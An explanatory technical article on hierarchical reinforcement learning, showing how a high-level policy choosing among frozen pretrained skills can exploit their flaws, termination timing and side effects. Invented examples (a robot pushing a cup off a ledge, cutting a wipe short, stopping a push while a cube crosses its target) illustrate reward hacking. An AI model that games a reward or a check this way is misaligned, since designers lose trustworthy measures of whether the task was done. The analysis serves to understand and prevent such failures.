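# How high-level policies exploit flaws and side effects of pretrained low-level skills

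## Frozen skills and the policy that chooses among them

Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods train a robot or software agent in layers, commonly two. The lower layer is a library of skills, each a policy trained beforehand to produce one kind of behaviour, such as grasping or walking. The upper layer is a high-level policy that learns which skill to run next, often from a reward that arrives only when the whole task is complete. Engineers can reuse one library for many tasks, which saves a great deal of training. But real skills have defects, such as stopping too early or knocking things over. The high-level policy learns from what the skills actually do, so if a defect happens to trigger the reward, training will steer the high-level policy towards it.

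Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, an agent receives the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to increase the expected total of future reward. Most methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay, so a distant reward counts for less than the same reward received sooner. The value of a state, written V(s), is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. When the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The designer's purpose affects training only through the reward, so training does not optimize for anything the reward leaves out.

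### Training the layers one after the other

A sparse task reward, which is given only when the whole task passes a completion check, is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because an agent that starts out acting at random may never finish the task and so never receive any reward. Pretrained skills are one way to address this problem.

Florensa, Duan and Abbeel (2017), in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, published an early and unusually clean version of the recipe. Their main robot is a simple simulated swimmer, but later systems follow much the same steps. They trained the skills first, by rewarding the swimmer for speed in any direction in an empty space. One neural network held all the skills. Alongside its ordinary inputs, it took a code with six possible values, which stayed the same for a whole practice run. Some versions added a bonus for runs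 in which the robot's position revealed which code was active. By the end of training, different codes mostly produced recognisably different ways of moving, such as forwards, backwards or sideways.

Then Florensa and colleagues froze the network's parameters and trained a high-level policy from scratch for each new task. In the mazes, that policy received the robot's joint readings and distance readings for nearby walls and goals. It picked one of the six codes and kept it for 500 time steps. An episode lasted at most 10,000 steps, so the policy made at most twenty decisions per episode. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal.

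The gain came largely from better exploration. When the swimmer took random actions for a million steps, it never moved more than two units from its start along either axis, which was not far enough to find a first reward in most of the tasks. Random choices among the frozen skills carried it far beyond that range. The two-layer versions then learned the mazes much faster than a baseline that got the speed reward as extra help. But some pretrained networks lacked a motion that a maze required, and high-level training could not supply it. One network for a snake-like robot had only a weak backward motion, and the high-level policy that used it never learned the maze that required moving backward.

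A skill can also take a finer instruction than a choice among six codes. For *HumanoidBench*, a set of 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid, Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a skill that moves the robot's left hand to a chosen point in space. The high-level policy gives this skill a command, the three coordinates of the target, instead of setting all 61 actuators. Pretraining ran for two billion steps over 36 hours, in 32,768 parallel copies of the simulator, with random forces pushing the robot's limbs to make the skill robust. The skill needed to be robust because it is frozen while the high-level policy trains, and a high-level policy that is still exploring sends it targets that jump about. On a task of moving a box across a table, the two-layer version reached very high success rates and clearly beat flat policies, meaning single policies that choose primitive actions directly.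 The study is a better example of frozen skills than of sparse reward, because the reward on that task gave 1,000 for success but also subtracted small amounts for distance at every step.

Newer systems keep this two-level design but change the skills or the high-level policy. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) pretrained 31 related skills for two-legged robots without any task reward, then trained high-level policies on mostly sparse-reward courses of hurdles, gaps and stairs. No single skill was best on every course. Skills that tightly restrict the commands the high-level policy can give speed up learning on the tasks they suit but are little use on others. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (2025) trained two policies, one per goal, froze both, and learned to combine them for a task that requires visiting one goal and then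 the other. In *HuGo* (2026), a large language model writes the high-level policy as program code and revises it using feedback from trial runs. Switching to a different low-level controller requires only a new description in the prompt.

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an agent with a pretrained skill for opening doors. The agent does not have to relearn the motor control for every task that involves a door. But if a door sticks and needs a push and a jiggle, the frozen skill may fail where a more flexible low-level policy would have coped, because freezing preserves a skill's flaws along with its useful behaviour.

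What this means for the high-level policy fits in one formula, which Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derive for their own layered method. Write h for the command, a for the primitive action and π for the frozen skill. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ after command h is

$$p(s' \mid s, h) = \int p(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s, h)\,da$$

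The integral averages over the primitive actions the skill might take, which leaves an expression with the same form as ordinary dynamics, but with commands in place of actions. For the high-level policy, the skill is therefore part of the environment. The training signal doesn't distinguish a flaw in the skill, such as a grasp that slips one time in five, from a feature of the physical world, such as a slippery floor.

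### Options, and what it is worth to call one

The formal version of a skill is an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it by three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there and returns control.

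In their example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open.

An option that times out needs a small extension to the basic definition, because the state alone does not show how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues let the policy and the termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the option began, and call such an option semi-Markov. The swimmer's skills are of this type, since they can start anywhere and always stop after 500 steps. Florensa and colleagues found that when they made the robot commit to each skill for much longer in a maze, it would keep bumping against a wall until the next switch.

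Sutton and colleagues show that when an agent in any MDP chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each to its end, the result is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which each choice can take a different amount of time. This holds because the probabilities of where an option ends, how much reward it collects and how long it takes depend only on the option and the state where it started, which is all the definition requires. The options must stay fixed, which freezing the skills ensures. If the skills kept learning, the same option called from the same state would give different results later in training, and the high-level policy would be learning a changing problem.

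Suppose the agent calls option o in state s at time t, and the option runs for k steps. The value of the call is

$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k}+\gamma^{k}\,V(s_{t+k})\,\right]$$

The first group of terms is the discounted reward received while the option runs. The last term is the value of the state where the option stops, multiplied by the discount factor raised to the number of steps the option ran.

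With a sparse task reward, the first group is zero for every call except the one that completes the task. The value of each earlier call depends only on how long the skill takes and how good a position it leaves the robot in. If γ is 0.99, a skill that ends after 10 steps in a state worth 0.5 has a value of 0.452, while one that takes 50 steps to reach a state worth 0.7 has a value of 0.424. The first skill is the better choice, even though the second leaves the robot in a better position.

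The usual learning rule has the same shape. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each Q value and nudges it after every experience. In the version for options, the nudge comes once per call, when the option ends:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r+\gamma^{k}\max_{o'}Q(s',o')-Q(s,o)\,\right]$$

Here r is the discounted reward from the whole run, s′ is the end state and α sets the size of the update. What happens during the run affects the update only through r, k and s′. A side effect is a change a skill makes to the world that isn't part of its purpose, such as breaking a vase while the arm reaches for the cup. Under this rule, a broken vase lowers the skill's estimated value only if it makes the end state worse for earning later reward or if somebody wrote a penalty for it. Sutton and colleagues describe it as a limitation that such methods treat each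 option as an opaque, indivisible unit. Much of their paper is about working inside options, for instance by interrupting one partway. A designer can do the same with a frozen library, but the plain pipeline does not.

The best policy over a given set of options can also fall short of the best policy overall. Sutton and colleagues show this in a grid of four rooms, with options that only walk to the hallways between them. Planning with these options produced a complete and optimal policy in two rounds of computation when the goal was in a hallway, but could never completely solve the task when the goal was in the middle of a room. This matters for exploits because the high-level policy ends up with whatever earns the most reward from the skills it has, even if those skills can't do what the designer wants or can only do it badly.

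### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a learned use of a skill's flaw or side effect that raises the measured reward without doing what the designer intended. A behaviour counts as an exploit only if training has reinforced it and the designer would object to how it raised the reward.

These exploits are a special case of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by trained systems and describes two ways in which optimisation goes wrong. In the first, the system earns a flawed reward without doing the intended task. The paper's example is a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could hide things in the wrong cabinets. In the second, the system breaks a constraint that its developers believed the training environment enforced. With a frozen library the two are hard to separate, because the skills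 are part of the environment. An exploit usually combines the two, since it needs a skill that does something it should not and a check that rewards it. The check may be a sensor, a rule in the simulator, or a learned success detector, which is a model that judges from observations whether a task has succeeded.

The frozen-skill literature has many examples of skill defects that cause failure without raising the high-level policy's reward. Florensa and colleagues also tried their method on Ant, a simulated legged robot that cannot get up once it has fallen. Each switch of skill could leave Ant in a posture that the next skill had not encountered in training, and in five runs that they plot, it fell over after fewer than six switches. Sferrazza and colleagues had pretrained their reaching skills on a simplified humanoid that had no hands and registered collisions only between its feet and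 the ground. On a package-moving task, the two-layer policy got closer to picking the package up but struggled to lift it, because it had never encountered lifting in training. In *HuGo*, the box slips out during lifting because both low-level controllers have trouble maintaining the contact force.

Compensating for a faulty low-level skill is milder than exploiting it, though the two are easy to confuse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that when a low-level controller cannot reliably carry out a subgoal, the high-level policy may learn strange behaviour to compensate, which hides the bug. For example, if an arm always sags ten centimetres below its target, the high-level policy might learn to aim ten centimetres high. The task gets done, so the designer doesn't notice the bug until somebody repairs the arm and the robot starts missing.

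Designers welcome some unexpected solutions. A famous example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Players conventionally make that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues recount that players at first wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. People don't call the move an exploit, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win at Go.

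The swimmer in the maze is a more borderline example. Florensa and colleagues noticed that turning skills were not critical in the mazes, because the robot could turn by pushing against a wall with a particular forward motion. The skills were trained in an empty space without walls, so this turn was a side effect that no one had trained for. The high-level policy learned to rely on it, which is mechanically how an exploit works. Florensa and colleagues report it without complaint. The robot reached the goal, and hitting a wall in simulation damages nothing. On an expensive physical robot, where collisions could cause damage, the same trajectory might well count as an exploit.

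Identifying an exploit therefore requires knowing what the designer wanted as well as seeing footage of the behaviour. Designers often work out what they wanted only after watching the footage. Documenting an exploit requires at least a high measured reward and separate evidence that the policy did not complete the intended task.

### An invented example: the cup and the tray

In this hypothetical example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, a robot must move a cup from a ledge into a tray below. Its library holds four frozen skills: grasp, carry, place and push. Grasp succeeds with probability 0.8, carry with 0.9 if the grasp succeeded, and place with 0.8 if the carry succeeded. A failed step ends the episode. The reward is 1 if a sensor in the tray fires and 0 otherwise, with no discounting for now. The designer wants the cup upright and unbroken in the tray.

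The intended chain succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576.

Engineers trained the push skill to shove objects out of the way, and it does that reliably. When the robot uses it on this cup, the cup goes off the ledge, and the tray sensor fires with probability 0.7. The sensor responds only to weight, so it can fire even if the cup is chipped or lying on its side. Calling push therefore has a value of 0.7, compared with 0.576 for starting the intended chain, so the policy learns to push.

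The high-level policy would probably soon settle on pushing. Suppose it begins by choosing among the four skills at random. It calls push first in a quarter of all episodes, and earns a reward that way in 17.5% of all episodes. The intended chain requires three correct choices in a row, which happens in one of every 64 episodes on average, and the chain can still fail, so it earns a reward in about 0.9% of episodes. Early in training, pushing therefore produces a reward about nineteen times as often as the intended behaviour.

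Suppose the engineers notice the pushing and blame the grasp skill. They retrain it until its success rate is 0.95, freeze it again and train a new high-level policy. The chain's success rate is now 0.684, still below 0.7, so the new policy still pushes, even though the engineers have removed three quarters of all grasping failures. When they raise place to 0.95 as well, the chain reaches 0.812 and the policy chooses the intended behaviour.

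| Library | Grasp, carry, place | Push | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 0.7 | pushing |
| Better grasp | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684 | 0.7 | pushing |
| Better grasp and place | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.812 | 0.7 | the intended chain |

The push skill and the sensor did not change, so a push in the last library would knock the cup off the ledge and set off the sensor as often as in the first. Whether training exploits this flaw depends on how it compares with the flaws of the other skills in the library. If the gripper wore down until grasp succeeded less than about 82% of the time, a retrained high-level policy would return to pushing.

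The comparison also tends to favour shortcuts, because success probabilities multiply along a chain, while a one-call exploit has to succeed only once. If ten skills in a row each work 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain works about 60 per cent of the time, less than the push's 70 per cent. Discounting favours the push further. If the chain takes 80 steps and the push takes 15, the chain's reward arrives 65 steps later, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for only 0.52 as much. Even a flawless chain is then worth less than the push. With γ at 0.999 the factor is 0.94, and the best library's chain is again worth more, at 0.76 against 0.7.

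Small changes to the rules of the episode can matter as much as the skills do. If a missed grasp left the cup standing, the robot could keep trying until it held the cup. The first library's chain would then be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just enough to beat the push without any retraining. If the cup were plastic and the designer only cared that it ended up somewhere in the tray, pushing would be a quicker solution than the one the designer had in mind, not an exploit, provided the sensor fired only when the cup was in the tray.

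*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring how well each skill works by itself before blaming the high-level policy. For this robot, those tests would expose the weak grasp and place skills. The push skill would most likely pass, because it does what its engineers trained it to do, and they would have no reason to include a ledge with a tray underneath in a test of pushing.

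## Ending a skill early, late or at a chosen moment

In the cup example, every skill ran until it finished, so the high-level policy could only choose which skill to call. A high-level policy can often also influence when a skill stops, and the stopping time can determine whether it receives the task reward. How much influence it has depends on how the designer lets skills end.

### Three ways to end a skill

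Many libraries give each skill its own termination condition, which engineers train in advance and freeze along with the skill. In *SkillMimicGen* (2024), a classifier predicts from the latest observation whether the current skill should end. The method in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) trains a similar classifier on recorded trajectories split into skill segments, with the last state of each segment labeled as an ending and all other states as non-endings. Both systems run their skills in a set order, so neither has a high-level policy that could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. *NBDI* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a high-level policy that chooses the next skill, and each pretrained skill runs until a predicted termination condition fires. If the condition fires in the wrong states and the high-level policy can reach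 them, the policy can learn to cut a skill short.

Other designers run every skill for a fixed number of steps. The swimmer's skills worked this way, and the high-level policy for the two-legged robots in *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* made a new choice every 5 steps on most courses. This avoids the errors a classifier can make in judging a state, but it can stop a skill partway through. If a skill lifts an object for five steps and lowers it over the next five, a five-step limit lets the high-level policy lift the object without lowering it, which the skill's designers may never have tested. A fixed duration also delays the response to surprises. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ship that has to pass a drawbridge with irregular opening times. If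 the bridge closes, a ship with fixed-length plans keeps following the old plan until its time runs out.

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and Rabbat, 2025) lets the high-level policy choose both a skill and its duration, which can be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps. It trains the skills at the same time as the high-level policy, but a designer could offer the same choice of durations with a library of frozen skills.

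The high-level policy has the most control when it can interrupt a running skill at any step. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024), the low-level policy stays frozen while the high-level policy learns which skill to run and when to end it. A policy with this freedom can stop a skill at the exact moment that earns a reward, or join the first parts of several skills into a motion that none of them was trained to produce.

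### A termination condition that fires too soon

The two exploits described here are invented, but they rest on design choices found in published systems. In the first, a robot must wipe a table and then drop its sponge into a bowl. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so the designer gives a reward of 1 when the wipe skill has ended by its own termination condition and the sponge is in the bowl. The engineers trained that condition, a classifier, on the last states of recorded wiping runs. In every recording, the arm finished raised above the right-hand edge of the table, so the classifier learned to recognise that pose regardless of the state of the table.

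The exploit then develops as follows:

1. While exploring, the high-level policy happens to call a reaching skill that leaves the arm raised above the right-hand edge.
2. It calls the wipe skill. Under Sutton and colleagues' definition, an option takes one action before the first test of its termination condition, so the arm moves very slightly.
3. The classifier fires because the arm is still in the pose it learned. The wipe skill hands back control after one step, and the table is still dirty.
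4. The high-level policy drops the sponge into the bowl and receives the reward.
5. Training raises the estimated value of reaching to the right-hand edge before wiping.

Suppose a full wipe takes 60 steps, while the detour takes 10 steps of reaching and 1 of wiping. If γ is 0.99 per step, discounting multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.547 after a full wipe and by 0.895 after the detour. The detour is therefore worth about 1.6 times as much, even if the full wipe never fails.

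Ending early helps the policy here only because the reward counts the ending as evidence that the work is done. If the reward used a reliable test of whether the table is clean, a false ending would waste a call and training would discourage it. The detour would also stop helping if the wipe skill started by lowering the arm, because the pose would no longer match after the first step.

Designers have reason to tie success to termination, since both are supposed to identify the point at which a skill has done its job. In *ReinforceGen* (2025), a skill in training receives a reward of 1 exactly when the state satisfies its termination condition. The reward uses the ground-truth condition, which avoids the wiping robot's problem. If engineers used a mistaken classifier both to stop the skill and to grade it, tests of the skill by itself would also count the empty runs as successes.

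### Catching a passing state

The second exploit works even when the termination conditions are correct. A robot must push a cube onto a marked square and leave it there. The designer's program checks the cube's position only when a skill ends. If the cube is on the square, the program gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The frozen push skill runs for 20 steps and pushes this cube too hard. The cube is on the square from step 12 to step 14 of the push, then slides off the table.

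If the skill always runs to its end, the check comes too late and the reward is 0. A high-level policy that can interrupt the skill will try stopping it at various times during exploration. Most attempts get no reward, but stopping at step 13 gets a reward of 1, so training reinforces it. The policy learns to get a perfect score without completing the task, because the episode ends while the cube is still moving.

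Other arrangements make this harder but not impossible. A policy that can only choose durations that are powers of two can call push for 8 steps and then for 4, which puts the check at step 12. With a fixed duration of five steps, the cube is off the square at the checks at steps 10 and 15. But if another skill can first pull the cube back a little, so that it crosses the square from step 14 to step 16, the check at step 15 succeeds. A frozen termination condition gives the policy the least control, since the condition would have to fire during the crossing.

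Passing through a goal is much easier than stopping there. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), real robots had to bring a cube to within 2 cm of a target position. In the pushing task, the cube was much more likely to move through the goal by accident than to come to rest there. The benchmark therefore defines success as having the cube at the goal when the episode ends, and separately reports whether it was ever there.

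Some other evaluations accept a momentary success. The evaluator for *OpenRUA* (2026) checks for success at every simulation step and keeps a success on record even if the state later changes. *SOLE-R1* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which briefly lifting an object counts. Neither is evidence of an exploit, and in *SOLE-R1* the success signal is used only for evaluation and never reaches the policy. But if a designer used such a rule as the training reward, the policy wouldn't need to time the ending of a skill, because any push that sent the cube across the square would count as a success.

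More frequent checks therefore help only if the goal condition also has to last. For a lifting task, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) requires the object to stay more than 4 cm high and within 5 cm of its goal position throughout the last second of a five-second episode. A cube sliding across a square would fail a test like that, and the policy could not change the test's timing by ending a skill. A learned success detector that ends the episode when it fires can be exploited in the same way as the cube robot's check, and it also makes errors of its own.

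### Counting calls instead of steps

A designer can also give the high-level policy a bad preference by miscounting time. Suppose two routes always reach the goal, and each earns a reward of 1. Route A takes 3 skill calls and 90 steps, while route B takes 5 calls and 40 steps.

| Route | Calls | Steps | Value at 0.95 per call | Value at 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90 | 0.857 | 0.405 |
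| B | 5 | 40 | 0.774 | 0.669 |

Discounting per call favours route A because it uses fewer calls, although it takes more than twice as long. Discounting per step favours the route with fewer steps. Both results hold for any discount factor below 1. A programmer who reuses ordinary Q-learning code and counts each call as one time step drops the exponent k from the update rule for options, and so discounts per call.

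The mistake is harmless if every skill runs for the same number of steps. With five-step skills, a discount of 0.99 per step equals about 0.951 per call, so both methods rank the routes identically. The mistake matters when durations vary, and the high-level policy can exploit it when it can control those durations.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues describe per-call discounting as the usual choice in hierarchical methods where each level keeps its own clock, and they point out that it shrinks a future penalty more when the high-level policy makes more calls before it. Suppose a catastrophe with a penalty of 1 is due in 60 steps, and the discount is 0.95 per call. The penalty counts for 0.95 if the policy makes a single 60-step call, but only 0.54 if it makes twelve five-step calls. Training favours the short calls because they reduce the penalty, even though the catastrophe happens at the same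 time in both cases. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the penalty counts for 0.547 however the policy divides up the time. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' method therefore discounts by elapsed time.

### What the interruption theorem guarantees

Interruption has a good theoretical justification. Suppose a high-level policy μ is partway through option o and has reached state s. Carrying on has value Q<sup>μ</sup>(s, o). Stopping and letting μ choose afresh has value V<sup>μ</sup>(s). Sutton and colleagues consider a new policy μ′ that makes the same choices as μ but stops an option whenever Q<sup>μ</sup>(s, o) is less than V<sup>μ</sup>(s). They prove that

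$$V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^{\mu}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The inequality is strict wherever the new policy has some chance of making an interruption.

The proof starts with an agent that uses the interruption rule during one option and then goes back to μ. The agent behaves as it would under μ until the interruption, when it switches to a continuation with a higher value, so its expected return can't fall. The same argument then applies to each later option.

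Ending a skill early can save many steps. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses a two-dimensional space using controllers that each head straight for a landmark. The best route that visits each chosen landmark takes 600 steps. When the agent can interrupt a controller before it reaches its landmark, it cuts the corners and needs 474 steps, close to the 425 of the best policy over primitive actions. In another example, one controller brings a moving mass to rest at position 1 and a second does the same at position 2. Running both to completion takes over 200 steps, because the mass has to stop almost completely halfway. Switching controllers while the mass is still moving reduces this to 121.

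In both examples the designer wanted speed and the reward measured speed, so a higher value meant a better result. But the theorem is only about expected reward, which can differ from what the designer wanted, as it does for the cube robot. The theorem applies to that robot only if the position check becomes an action that the policy can take after stopping a skill, because the theorem assumes that rewards depend on states and actions, not on where one skill ends and another begins. When the cube is on the square at step 13, continuing the push is worth 0. If μ would request the check in that state, stopping is worth 1. The theorem then guarantees that interrupting the push, which is the exploit, increases expected reward.

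The guarantee also depends on correct values, which an agent doesn't have while it is still learning. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, construct a small problem, with two options of two actions each, in which the interruption rule does badly. The agent's option selector adds a bonus to the estimated values of options it has rarely tried, but the interruption test compares the estimates without the bonus. The test can therefore keep the current option running when the selector would switch to another to explore it. After T rounds, the interrupting agent has earned at least (T − 2)/64 less reward than the best policy, whereas the shortfall of an agent that chooses again at every step grows only with the logarithm of T.

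The theorem also doesn't cover cutting off a skill after a fixed time, unless switching at that point is worth at least as much as continuing. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) applies the theorem to language-model agents that work in alternating sessions, treating each session as an option. Stopping a session after a fixed number of experiments can interrupt it at a bad time, so the analysis also assumes that the losses from interruption shrink geometrically as the limit rises. In the measurements, a limit of five experiments kept most of the gains.

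### Learning when to stop

If stopping whenever something else looks better raises reward, a termination condition trained on reward should learn to stop often. Researchers have seen this in option-critic, a method that Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017. It trains the options' policies and their termination conditions together from the task reward. Write β(s, o) for the probability that option o stops in state s. Each update moves β in the direction of

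$$-\left[\,Q(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q(s,o')\,\right]$$

The current option can't be worth more than the best option, so the term in brackets is never positive. As Liu and Jing point out, the update raises the termination probability β wherever another option has a higher estimated value, and never lowers it. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) replaces the maximum in the update with the average value of the high-level policy's choices, so an option that is better than average can become longer. But if the high-level policy always picks the best option, the average equals the maximum and the update again never lowers β.

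Liu and Jing then tested whether the learned endings helped. They trained option-critic agents in a grid of four rooms and compared them with agents that chose an option at every step. On a version of the task that penalized each move, they froze the trained agents and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal. Agents with learned termination took 962.5 steps with one option and 117.4 with eight. Agents that stopped every option after one step took 963.2 and 122.5, so they gained almost as much from having more options.

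The results were less consistent in the original version of the task, which gave a reward only at the goal. With two options, learned termination cut the number of steps late in training by 11.6% to 23.8%, depending on how randomly the agent moved. With eight options, it increased them by 11.1% to 37.0%. In tests with neural networks, the effect had no consistent direction. These results are good evidence that learned termination did not cause option-critic's improvement with more options in the grid, but weaker evidence about larger systems.

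*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes how option-critic can degenerate, either because options shrink to a single action or because one option takes over the whole task and never ends. The paper adds a small constant to the termination update to keep options from shrinking.

Harb and colleagues justify such a constant as the deliberation cost η of each switch, which stands for the computation needed to choose again. The termination update adds η to the current option's advantage, so an alternative has to be better by more than η before the update makes stopping more likely. Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability 0.9 at each step and γ is 0.99, the average cost per step is about 0.11η, compared with η for an option that always stops after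 one step. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) credits Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor with discouraging short options earlier, by adding a time penalty to interruption in 2014.

A fixed cost is hard to set because its effect depends on the size of a task's values, as Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) note in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*. If η is too low, the options still collapse, and if it is too high, the agent sticks with an option after a better one appears. A later variant reduces the cost as an option runs for longer, but Ammoura and colleagues argue that this can favour long options that are no longer useful. Their own cost is the gap between the value of the current option and that of its best alternative, or zero when the alternative is at least as good.

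Ammoura and colleagues train this cost separately to match the value gap. Training it to maximise reward would push it to zero, because a cost only subtracts from the total. In a navigation task called Pinball, where the goal moves partway through training, their agents succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes after the move, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost. They used ten random seeds per method and present their conclusions as descriptive.

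These option-critic experiments all train the options as well as the policy that chooses among them. They show that maximising reward can push towards very short skills, but they don't document a high-level policy exploiting a frozen library. With frozen skills, stopping after every step would leave the high-level policy choosing among the next actions that the skills propose, which isn't necessarily an exploit. Sutton and colleagues discuss switching at every step as the extreme case of interruption, and note that the longer options can still help calculate the values used to switch more quickly.

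The frozen-skill method in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the high-level policy's choices of skills and stopping times move away from those learned in pretraining. The penalty discourages unusual stopping times, including well-timed interruptions like the cube robot's, but a large enough task reward could still outweigh it.

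## Relying on bad end states and side effects

A high-level policy can benefit from a skill's flaws even without controlling when the skill stops. It can let each skill finish and use the state left behind, which includes everything the skill moved, whether or not the skill was meant to move it.

### Many end states count as success

Engineers usually reward a skill in training for achieving its own goal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a skill library in which the pick skill receives a reward of 1 whenever it grasps an object and picks it up, and the pull skill receives 1 whenever it moves an object at least 5 cm towards the robot. With a pick reward like this, lifting a hammer by its head earns as much as lifting it by its handle. Training therefore does not favour the handle, even if the robot's next task is to drive in a nail.

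The next skill may work from only some of these end states. In *ManiSkillFormer* (2026), a robot pours with three skills that grasp a container, move it and rotate it. If the gripper grasps the container at its edge while pointing straight down, the grasp is secure, but the rotate skill can't produce the pouring motion.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, express the problem with two sets of states. Write I<sub>i</sub> for the states from which skill i succeeds, and E<sub>i</sub> for the states in which its successful runs end. (Lee and colleagues call I<sub>i</sub> the initiation set, a stricter use of the term than in the definition of an option.) A successful run of one skill always leaves the next skill somewhere it can work if

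$$E_i \subseteq I_{i+1}$$

Engineers who train each skill separately have no guarantee of this. *AtomBridge* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of probabilities, defining the "skill-chaining gap" as the mismatch between the end states a fixed policy produces on one task and the ready states in the next task's demonstrations.

### What happens from an unfamiliar start

A neural network skill outputs an action for any input, so it will run from states it never saw in training, but its actions there may be useless. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulated kitchens. They used frozen skills that were trained to imitate demonstrations of tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. From their usual starting states, the skills succeeded 79.0% of the time on average.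 In chains of three skills, 88.5% of episodes completed the first skill, 34.3% the second and 7.6% the third.

Three independent steps that each succeed 79% of the time would all succeed about 49% of the time, so most of the loss came from running the skills in sequence. But Wagh and colleagues had picked the ten worst chains, those in which at most 30% of episodes succeeded. Across all twenty chains, 28.6% of episodes succeeded.

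They then used the simulator to put parts of the scene back to normal whenever a skill stalled. In this smaller set of runs, 9.8% of episodes succeeded with no help.

| What the simulator put back | Episodes that completed all three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Robot arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and displaced secondary objects | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

Resetting the arm alone made no difference beyond noise. The object the next skill had to handle was typically within about a centimetre of its normal position. The failures came mostly from drawers and objects that earlier skills had moved and that the next skill often didn't need to touch. In eight attempts per state, at least one succeeded from a clean start, but all eight failed from a state that earlier skills had left behind.

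Other tests support this. *Long-VLA* (2025) tested a robot model on the same tasks separately and in sequence, and its success rate on individual tasks fell when it had to start where the previous one ended. Using one policy for all the skills doesn't fully solve the problem. In *UniCross* (2026), a single policy controls a robot hand as it grasps an object, moves it and then turns or slides it within the hand, but the last phase still succeeds less often than when tested separately.

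Whether a leftover change does harm depends on the next skill. An open drawer is a side effect if the next skill puts a bowl on top of the cabinet, but a precondition if it puts the bowl in the drawer. Wagh and colleagues trained a separate skill to return drawers to their normal position. It raised the success rate from 0% to 27% in a chain where an open drawer was in the way, but in a chain where the next skill operated the drawer itself, it undid useful work and lowered the success rate from 32% to 21%.

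### Adversarial skill chaining

Lee and colleagues tackled the mismatch on two simulated furniture tasks. In one, a robot arm attaches four legs to a table top. In the other, it builds a chair from two side supports, front legs, a seat and a back. Each task has four steps, and each step has its own skill. In pretraining, the furniture parts started within about 2 cm and 3 degrees of their standard positions. During a full assembly, the robot can knock unattached parts well outside that range.

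The paper describes plain chaining as a failure but gives no success rate for it. The main baseline is policy sequencing, which Clegg and colleagues published in 2018. It retrains each skill to start from the end states of the previous one. This gets harder along the chain, because a skill that learns to handle more varied starting states tends to produce more varied end states, which the next skill must then learn to handle.

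Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each skill to finish in a state that suits the next one. After pretraining, their method goes through the skills repeatedly and does the following for each skill i:

1. It runs the skill from one of the environment's normal starting states or from a saved end state of the previous skill.
2. If the run succeeds, it saves the start state as a good start and the end state as a possible start for the next skill.
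3. It trains a network, D<sub>i</sub>, to output 1 for good starts of skill i and 0 for end states of the previous skill.
4. It updates the skill with a reward that includes a bonus for ending well.

The reward for skill i is

$$R_i=\lambda_1R_i^{\text{task}}+\lambda_2R_i^{\text{imitation}}+\lambda_3\,\mathbb{1}[s'\in E_i]\,D_{i+1}(s')$$

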